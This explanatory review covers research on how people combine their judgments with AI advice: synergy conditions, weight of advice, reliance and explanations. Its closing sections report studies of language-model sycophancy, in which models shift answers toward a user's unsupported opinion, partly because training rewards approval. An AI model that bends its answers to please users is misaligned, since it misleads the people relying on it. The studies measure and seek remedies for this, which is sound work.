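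In the notation above, Human Correction means p(1 − d0) > m(1 − d1), and Algorithmic Correction means m × d1 > p × d0. When the AI is the better member, Human Correction is enough by itself, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

The endoscopists sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI had both given. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version for such pairs. It requires the margins of Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction to each exceed the number of shared right answers the pair abandoned minus the number of shared wrong answers it corrected. The proofs amount to careful counting and are hard to dispute, but a hospital can't use them to predict whether its doctors will meet the conditions.

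The theorem shows that a pair can do worse than the model alone even if the person meets a common standard for good use of AI, which is to follow the model more than half the time when it is right and reject it more than half the time when it is wrong. For example, with a d1 of 60 percent and a d0 of 40 percent, the pair would score 69 on our 100 questions, one point less than the model.

Campagner and colleagues then applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and gave a final one. The d1 and d0 figures here follow from their counts, and everything is in percent:

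| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | d1 | d0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 9 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 14 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 15 |
| Inflamed lesions, endoscopy | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 15 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 22 |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 36 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 10 |

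The pairs beat both members in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better, the pairs did better than the clinicians but worse than the AI, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in about 85 to 91 percent of the cases where only they were right, so they were still correcting the AI. They scored below it because they also kept their own answer in 59 to 84 percent of the cases where only the AI was right. On the MRI scans, heart tracings and bleeding risk, they accepted so few of the AI's corrections that they would have scored below it even if it had never misled them. The pairs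 came close on the inflamed lesions, with 21 fewer right answers than the AI out of 4,480.

A stronger AI makes synergy harder, and the formula explains this without assuming that people behave differently. The better the AI is compared with the person, the larger m is compared with p, and the more selective the person has to be. People may also grow complacent when working with a very good AI, but these studies can't show this because they cover different tasks, none varied only the AI's accuracy, and in two of the four failures the AI's lead was only 3 or 4 points.

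Good choices between the clinician's answer and the AI's explain only part of the improvement in the colitis study, where the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the clinicians' first ones. Those choices added 33. The other 37 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had given the same answer and the clinician then changed it, which corrected 52 answers and spoiled 15. Some of that gain may simply be the benefit of a second look. The X-ray pairs gained 33 right answers by choosing well, but lost a net 6 when an answer that both had given was changed.

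Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because some of the counts don't match the studies as described. For example, 21 people reading 20 heart tracings should produce 420 decisions, but the counts add up to 840.

### What a fixed rule cannot do

Campagner and colleagues built on proofs about when synergy is impossible from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022). Donahue and colleagues divide cases into types and assume that the joint error on each type lies between the person's average error and the algorithm's. Synergy is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, if neither party's error varies from type to type, or if the person's weight in the joint answer is always the same.

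In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half the patients are of each type:

| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

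The joint error is smaller than the algorithm's because doctors rely more on the algorithm where it is strong and more on themselves where it is weak. Suppose their strengths differed less, with errors of 1 for doctors and 0.35 for the algorithm on the first type of case, and 0.5 and 0.65 on the second. The same weights would then give a joint error of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If doctors instead put 90 percent of the weight on themselves for the first type and 10 percent for the second, the joint error would be 0.79, worse than either alone. Doctors and the algorithm can both find the same type of case harder and still achieve synergy, as long as their relative strengths differ enough.

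This kind of synergy makes some people worse off. For patients of the second type, the doctor alone would have had an error of 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in their model. If the pair did better than the doctor on every type, the algorithm would have to do so too, and then no pair could beat the algorithm.

Their result on constant weights is consistent with the arithmetic of averaging, where a fixed weight of one half could beat the better forecaster. They assume that the joint error falls between the two individual errors, which rules out cancelling. Errors cannot cancel in a yes-or-no answer, which is why a person with equal d1 and d0 could never beat the model.

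Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that combining judgments according to each party's confidence can fail even when both parties are perfectly calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that exactly 75 percent of the cases a party rates at 75 percent turn out positive. Any fixed rule for turning two such probabilities into a yes or no does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

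An invented example with 18 patients shows how. Each party answers "ill" when its probability is above 50 percent, and the rule is to average the two probabilities and do the same:

| Patients | Person | Model | Truth | Person's answer | Model's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | healthy | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | healthy | right | wrong | wrong |
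| 6 | 75% | 100% | ill | right | right | right |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | ill | right | right | right |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | ill | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | ill | wrong | right | right |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the person gives eight patients a 75 percent chance of being ill, and six of them are. Each party alone makes three mistakes, but the rule produces four, and so would following whoever is more confident. The person's 75 percent is accurate across those eight patients, but the ones to whom the model gives 33 percent are all healthy.

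Someone with records of past cases could discover this, answer "healthy" whenever one party says 75 percent and the other says 33 percent, and get all 18 right. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that success depends on learning how the two parties' judgments relate to each other. Their theorem makes an exception when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, because following that party is then always safe. One party could therefore make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct mistakes it is certain about.

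Campagner and colleagues describe this theorem as being about rules that use only overall accuracy, but it also covers rules that use each party's confidence in the case at hand. It is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such situations arise. The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the score is instead the squared error of the probability, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

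### Less room beside a better model

A person can improve on a model only where the model is wrong. If the model scores 95 out of 100, a pair can gain at most 5 points by choosing well between their answers, and less if the person also misses some of the questions the model got wrong. The person also has more chances to make the result worse, because the model is right in most of their disagreements.

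Suppose the person always scores 60 alone and knows the answer to half of the questions the model gets wrong. As before, the person follows the model on 80 percent of the questions where only it is right and on 30 percent of those where only the person was right:

| Model alone | Only person right | Only model right | Pair | d1 the pair must exceed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 25 | 75.5 | 58% |
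| 80 | 10 | 30 | 81 | 77% |
| 90 | 5 | 35 | 86.5 | 90% |
| 95 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 89.25 | 95% |

The person is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row, yet the pair scores 5.5 points higher than the weakest model alone and almost 6 points lower than the strongest. The pair's score rises with each row, so the person gains more from working with a stronger model but adds less to what that model would score alone.

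Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, the person and the AI rely partly on the same information, but the person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence. For example, a doctor might suspect a disease because of a blood test, then become more confident when the AI agrees, even though the AI's answer is based on the same test.

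The effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information the person already has. If the overlap is small, a person with AI help judges better than either the person or the AI alone, until the AI becomes good enough to do better by itself. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes people's judgments worse, because they count the shared evidence twice. A stronger AI produces synergy, and an even stronger one does better alone. If the overlap is large, synergy never occurs, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

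A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, however good it became. The AI eventually does better than the person in all three cases because Amin and colleagues assume that people keep double counting. People who learned to use the AI's advice better could stay ahead of it for longer.

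## How much weight people give the model's answer

To measure how far advice changes someone's mind, psychologists ask for an estimate, show the person an adviser's estimate and then ask for a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

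On the first Saturday, the restaurant owner expected 140 guests, the chatbot estimated 90, and she settled on 110. She moved her estimate by 30 guests across a gap of 50, so her weight of advice was 30/50, or 0.6. It would have been 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's. When the two initial estimates are close, a small change can produce an extreme ratio. If she had expected 91 guests and dropped to 88 after the chatbot estimated 90, the ratio would have been 3. Researchers therefore often leave out such cases or cap the ratio at 1.

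### About a third of the way

When the adviser is another person, people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, gives 37 percent for advisers with a neutral description, 32 percent when the description suggested poor advice and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. One explanation, which Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) discuss, is that people know their own thoughts but not the adviser's. People also give about the same total weight to others' opinions whether they receive two, four or eight of them.

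People lose the most accuracy by discounting advice when the adviser is a much better judge than they are, as a good language model may be. Suppose the owner asks a colleague whose errors are independent of hers and have the same spread of 10 guests. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the spread to 7.1, and moving 37 percent of the way toward the colleague's estimate would give 7.3, which is barely worse. But if the colleague's spread is only 5, the best weight on the advice is 80 percent, which gives 4.5. Moving 37 percent of the way gives 6.6, which is worse than the 5 she would get by copying the colleague.

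These figures assume that she moves the same share of the way each time. If she instead adopted her equally skilled colleague's figure on 37 percent of Saturdays and ignored it on the others, her average weight would still be 0.37. But her spread would stay at 10, because her errors and the colleague's would never be averaged together.

People sometimes ignore advice, sometimes adopt it and sometimes compromise, so Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model a revision in two steps. The person first chooses one of these responses and then, if they compromise, decides how far to move. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this type of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

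### Numbers with an AI label

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), people playing a forecasting game gave AI advice about as much weight as a human expert's. The 69 participants, who played as part of a university course, took the role of a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After making a first forecast, they saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight was 0.38 for the organisation's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert.

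None of the differences was statistically reliable, and each source appeared alone on only two tasks, in a fixed order, so the experiment can't rank the sources. The researchers wrote every recommendation in advance, and the weights show how people respond to a labeled number. People may respond differently to a chatbot that gives reasons for its answer.

Liu and Sinchaisri's main method produced much higher weights from the same data, 0.65 for the organisation's AI and 0.55 for each of the other sources. It fits a single weight to all the revisions for each source, which makes a revision count more when the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, if someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away and 60 units towards advice that is 100 away, the two weights of advice are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The fitted weight is almost 0.6 because the second revision counts far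 more. The higher fitted weights suggest that participants moved proportionally further when the advice differed more from their own view, so the figure of "about a third of the way" depends partly on how researchers take the average.

In another part of the game, the researchers made the organisation's AI miss by exactly as much as the personal AI, in the opposite direction, so averaging the two recommendations would have given a perfect forecast. Participants were still off by 24.9 units on average, and Liu and Sinchaisri's calculations suggest that this was mainly because they still gave weight to their own first forecasts.

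Weight of advice also doesn't account for people who never see the advice. In each of ten rounds, participants had to type a code under time pressure to reveal the personal AI's recommendation. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time.

Ratings of trust can't replace these measurements. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with another participant. Yet the two groups' donations did not differ reliably from each other or from those of people who had no advice. The human and AI advisers who named a figure suggested nearly the same amount, about £36, so the donations were unlikely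 to reveal any effect of greater trust in the AI. Because the task has no correct answer, it also can't show whether anyone judged well.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found people deferring to AI advice that was nearly always wrong. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some of them had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model tended to invent an answer. (Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.)

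In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI left 36 percent of the questions unanswered, while those with access to it left 6 percent unanswered. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using saved answers from the model. This time, participants without AI left 44 percent of the questions unanswered, and those with access left 3 percent.

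Three larger experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Participants | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
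|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | no | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 812 | yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 843 | no | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 843 | yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 853 | no | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 853 | yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the unpaid groups, people without AI were right 27.5 percent of the time and people with it 9.2 percent. Participants in the 812-person experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those who were unpaid, the average was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also reports that AI advice raised people's confidence in themselves and in the AI. In its first study, confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who had asked for advice.

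Paying for accuracy raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. It also led them to ask for advice less often when they had the choice. In the 843-person experiment, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions with the payment and 5.3 without it. But most of their answers were still wrong, and under that payment rule it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50 percent sure. Over the six questions in that experiment, the average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without AI.

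Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice can't be sensible delegation. They are right if delegation is judged by its results, but it is less clear that the people were being unreasonable. Someone who has no idea of the answer and believes that chatbots are usually right has a good reason to repeat the chatbot's suggestion. The fall in accuracy is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know" responses, because it means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. The researchers have not yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually correct.

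Another difference between the film experiments and the forecasting game helps to explain their opposite results. Forecasters had to write down their own figure before they saw any advice, so they already had an estimate they could keep. The film participants did not have to write down an answer first, and many of them would have had none without the AI.

### The same average weight, different scores

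Whether people follow a model too little or too much on average matters less than when they follow it. In the 100-question example, the person and the model disagree about which answer to give on 40 questions where one of them is right, 25 times the model and 15 times the person. Imagine three people in this position who each follow the model on 20 of the 40:

| | Followed when the model was right | Followed when the person was right | Score |
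|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge of advice | 20 of 25 | 0 of 15 | 80 |
| Coin tosser, on average | 12.5 of 25 | 7.5 of 15 | 65 |
| Poor judge of advice | 5 of 25 | 15 of 15 | 50 |

All three follow the model half the time, but their scores differ by up to 30 points. The poor judge ignores most of the good advice and accepts all of the bad, so the same person can both underweight advice and defer to it. The three differ in a skill researchers call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. In the earlier formula, this skill is the gap between d1 and d0.

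### Advice that contradicts a first answer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what we already believe, can distort this skill. People with this bias accept AI advice more readily when it matches their first view. Weight of advice can't measure this directly, because a person whose first estimate equals the advice has no distance to move, so researchers look at how people react when the AI contradicts them.

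In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to it. At that rate, someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about a quarter of the time at 5.

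This would be sensible if confident people were usually right. But participants got only 37 percent of the puzzles right on their own, with an average confidence of 3.7. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy to 50 percent, although they could see on the screen that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past. They evidently kept many wrong answers. The clinicians caught in the "dominance trap" also kept their own diagnoses in most of the cases where only the AI was right. Neither result proves confirmation bias, since people may simply have overestimated their own ability.

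People can also adopt the model's answer and then look for reasons to support it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. People were more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong.

In another experiment by the same team, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with the older model GPT-3.5 and then revised the probability. Someone who began undecided and shifted by the average amount would have ended up 82 percent sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69 percent sure when it was wrong. People therefore trusted the model's right answers more than its wrong ones, but not by enough to match its accuracy. Their final answers were right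 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model.

The researchers went through the 72 conversations in which the person ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, a standard remedy for confirmation bias. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve reliably, because most of the advice they resisted was correct.

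### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence score could help people decide when to follow a model, provided that it tracks the model's accuracy and people use it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's stated confidence learned over repeated trials to predict more accurately whether its answer was right. Confidence scores have a less dependable effect in ordinary use. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people felt more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but this does not show that their decisions were better.

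Cohen and colleagues also tested a display of the AI's probability for each possible answer. On the visual puzzles, people who saw it scored 60.5 percent, which was not reliably better than people who saw only the AI's answer. On LSAT questions, they scored 47.0 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only the answer.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report that people move away from an AI's judgment as the AI becomes more confident. Their 373 participants rated whether statements about events such as car accidents were true, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). Beside each statement, they saw a rating on the same scale from a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants' ratings were further from the detector's when it was very confident, especially when it accused someone of lying.

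Part of this may come from the scale itself. A participant who always gives half the detector's score will be 5 points away from it when it shows 10 and 20 points away when it shows 40, despite being equally sceptical both times. The greater reluctance to accept accusations is harder to explain this way, because the scale is symmetrical.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that people discounted good advice. Loconte's team measured how well each set of scores separated truths from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that was right 89 percent of the time scored 0.90, but people who used it scored only 0.76.

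### Adding explanations

Explanations make people follow AI advice more often, and two experiments from 2026 show how much of this is mere persuasion. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong AI answers that people accepted; some follow from other figures in the two papers:

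| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | nothing more | 68 | 56 |
| Mishra and colleagues | explanation | 72 | 60 |
| Palod and colleagues | nothing more | 61 | 53 |
| Palod and colleagues | argument that the answer is right | 75 | 58 |
| Palod and colleagues | the model's full reasoning | 76 | 55 |
| Palod and colleagues | summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 |
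| Palod and colleagues | arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Across all the groups in the car experiment, explanations made people accept more of the right advice but did not reliably change how much of the wrong advice they accepted. The researchers could not statistically distinguish this from a general increase in agreement. Agreeing more still raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its technical details, which made them accept more of both the right and the wrong advice. The group that saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations did best, with 66.9 percent of its decisions correct, but accepting every recommendation would have made 75 percent correct.

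In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted was about 21 points both for them and for people who read the model's full reasoning. The figures therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so differences of ten points between groups could easily be due to chance.

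*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

In Cohen and colleagues' research, explanations helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones on LSAT questions. The AI was right on six out of ten questions. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5 percent of the right ones and replaced 27.5 percent of the wrong ones with the correct answer. With explanations written by ChatGPT, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. People's overall accuracy increased from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, well above the AI's 60 percent. On the visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation did not improve accuracy over the answer alone.

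A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against its text, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent, which fits this reading. The LSAT result still needs a larger test, because it comes from groups of 20 people who each answered ten questions. Even with the explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

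## How an agreeable assistant shifts its answer toward the user

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the advice before anyone saw it, so only the person could change their answer. A chatbot can also change its answer in response to the user's. If the restaurant owner types "I'm expecting about 140 on Saturday, what do you think?", she may get a higher estimate than if she had described only the weather and the bookings. Some of that shift is sensible, because she knows her restaurant and her guess is evidence. Sycophancy is any shift beyond what that evidence justifies, and much of the research on it is about distinguishing it from the sensible part.

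### Training on approval

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training will reward agreement. Early studies, beginning with one by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, found that sycophancy often grew after such training and was stronger in larger models. In 2025 OpenAI blamed a lapse into sycophancy on training that gave too much weight to short-term preferences.

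Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false claim. In their idealised model of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose an untrained model endorses a user's false claim in 20 percent of its answers, and endorsements earn one point more reward than corrections. Training with a β of 1 raises the share to 40 percent, and a β of 2 raises it to 65 percent. If the untrained model endorsed the claim only 1 percent of the time, a β of 2 would raise the share to just 7 percent. Training therefore changes a model's answers least on questions where the model was nearly certain to begin with.

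Newer evidence suggests that human preferences are only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. People often favoured agreement most when the user was right, which is not a fault. But on false claims about morals and relationships, the gap ranged from 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, to slightly below zero in a five-country collection designed to capture diverse values.

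A small gap can still matter because training amplifies it. Bhattacharjee's team found two other sources of agreement. Developers use language models as graders, and a grader told to reward qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony may give lower scores to responses that correct the user. When the team trained a small model using a grader with such instructions, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions played those qualities down. The effect was modest, and the team had picked the qualities most likely to produce it. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A chatbot that stores information about its user may therefore be a less independent partner.

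*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models for flattery and for agreement with the user's position, and found no substantial trend toward more of either in newer models.

### Disagreement from another model

To judge whether a model shifts too far in response to advice, researchers need to know how far it should have shifted. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, solved this by telling the model how accurate its adviser was. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave its choice. They then told it that another language model, correct on a stated percentage of such questions, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The researchers had invented both the second model and its answers.

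By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80 percent sure of an answer should drop to 63 percent when an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. On average, Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37 percent and make it switch answers. It reacted to supporting advice almost correctly, at 1.095 times the ideal. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet the model switched more often than not when such an adviser contradicted it, unless it had started out at least 77 percent sure.

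These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, the model switched its answer after opposing advice 39 percent of the time instead of 85 percent, although it still overreacted to the advice by a factor of 2. The drop in switching disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model.

Kumaran and colleagues doubt that this is simply sycophancy. They argue that a sycophantic model would also overweight supporting advice, and they note that Gemma changed its answer less readily when it was confident or could see its first answer. The experiment did not present the advice as a user's opinion, but a user may similarly sway a model more by stating a guess before it answers than by objecting afterward, when its first answer is already in the conversation.

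### Subtracting the effect of a stranger's opinion

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the influence of the user from the influence of any opinion at all. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. In one version of each question nobody had expressed a view, in another a named third person believed in a particular outcome, and in another the user did. The table converts the average shifts into what would happen to a probability that started at 50 percent:

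| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 60 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 55 | 57 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 57 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 48 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 49 | 76 |

Every model shifted its answer more toward the user's opinion than toward a third person's, and the difference was statistically reliable. The difference was small for GPT-4o mini, because the third person's opinion already produced most of the shift. The two Llama models hardly responded to the third person's opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's. Comparing only the first and last versions would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy, including the part that a third person's opinion also produced.

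Atwell and colleagues also compared each final probability with the one Bayes' rule gave from the model's other estimates. When a model had already moved too far on the evidence, the user's opinion usually pushed it further from the right probability. When it had moved too little, the user's opinion tended to bring it closer, though not for a good reason.

### The Pander Score

The most recent of these measures is based on the wording of ordinary replies. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote about 32 prompts for each of 349 factual claims. Some prompts implied that the user believed the claim and others that the user doubted it, but none was meant to offer new evidence. Other language models then judged how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed in the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's confidence against the user's, both in log-odds, multiplied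 by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the reply's confidence shifts about a fifth as much as the user's.

| Flagship model, August 2026 | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 gives a claim a 20 percent probability when the user is undecided. If the user is 90 percent sure of the claim, a score of 28 means that the reply will express about 32 percent. With a score of 70, the reply will express 54 percent, which is mild support for a claim the model otherwise rates as unlikely.

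The second column covers prompts that assign a task and assume the claim is true. For example, a doctor might ask for a report recommending discharge because the symptoms "clearly" show no serious risk. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. All 18 models they tested scored higher on these tasks than in conversation. The restaurant owner could run into the same problem by asking for a fish order for 140 guests instead of asking how many guests to expect.

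The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Two models wrote the test prompts, and in conversation every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The test also covers only a single reply, so it can't show whether a model gives way after three rounds of argument. A model could also score zero by never changing its answer, which would make it a poor partner for someone with useful information.

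### Models that adopt whatever they read

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad offer a different explanation of sycophancy in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). They argue that the usual account puts too much emphasis on the user. Models revise their answers in response to claims in the text they are given, whoever made the claims. This habit is useful, but on this view it leads to factual sycophancy when a model gives too much weight to an unsupported opinion.

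The team took multiple-choice questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. If the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But they adopted the user's wrong answer more often than a neutral third party's, which agrees with the BASIL results.

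The researchers also tested whether the models agreed more when they expected the user to read the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, which is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. RLHF could still be a cause, because training on approval could teach models to adopt users' claims habitually, even when no user will see the answer.

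Sycophancy and useful updating rose and fell together, which is the most important result for a pair. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also failed to adopt many corrections from sources it had reason to trust.

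Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models less responsive to other sources, even though the instructions didn't mention those sources. In two small open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general ability, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for 1,000 weights that supported updating on reliable sources, about a third were the same as the sycophancy weights. Repeated searches for the sycophancy weights overlapped by 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours appear to rely on only some of the same weights.

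One remedy in *BASIL* had similarly mixed results. Atwell and colleagues retrained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent probability estimates. This removed about 90 percent of the extra shift caused by the user, but the model, which had ignored third parties' opinions, now shifted considerably in response to them too. When the researchers averaged five estimates per question instead of taking one, the total shift after a user's opinion was larger than before the retraining.

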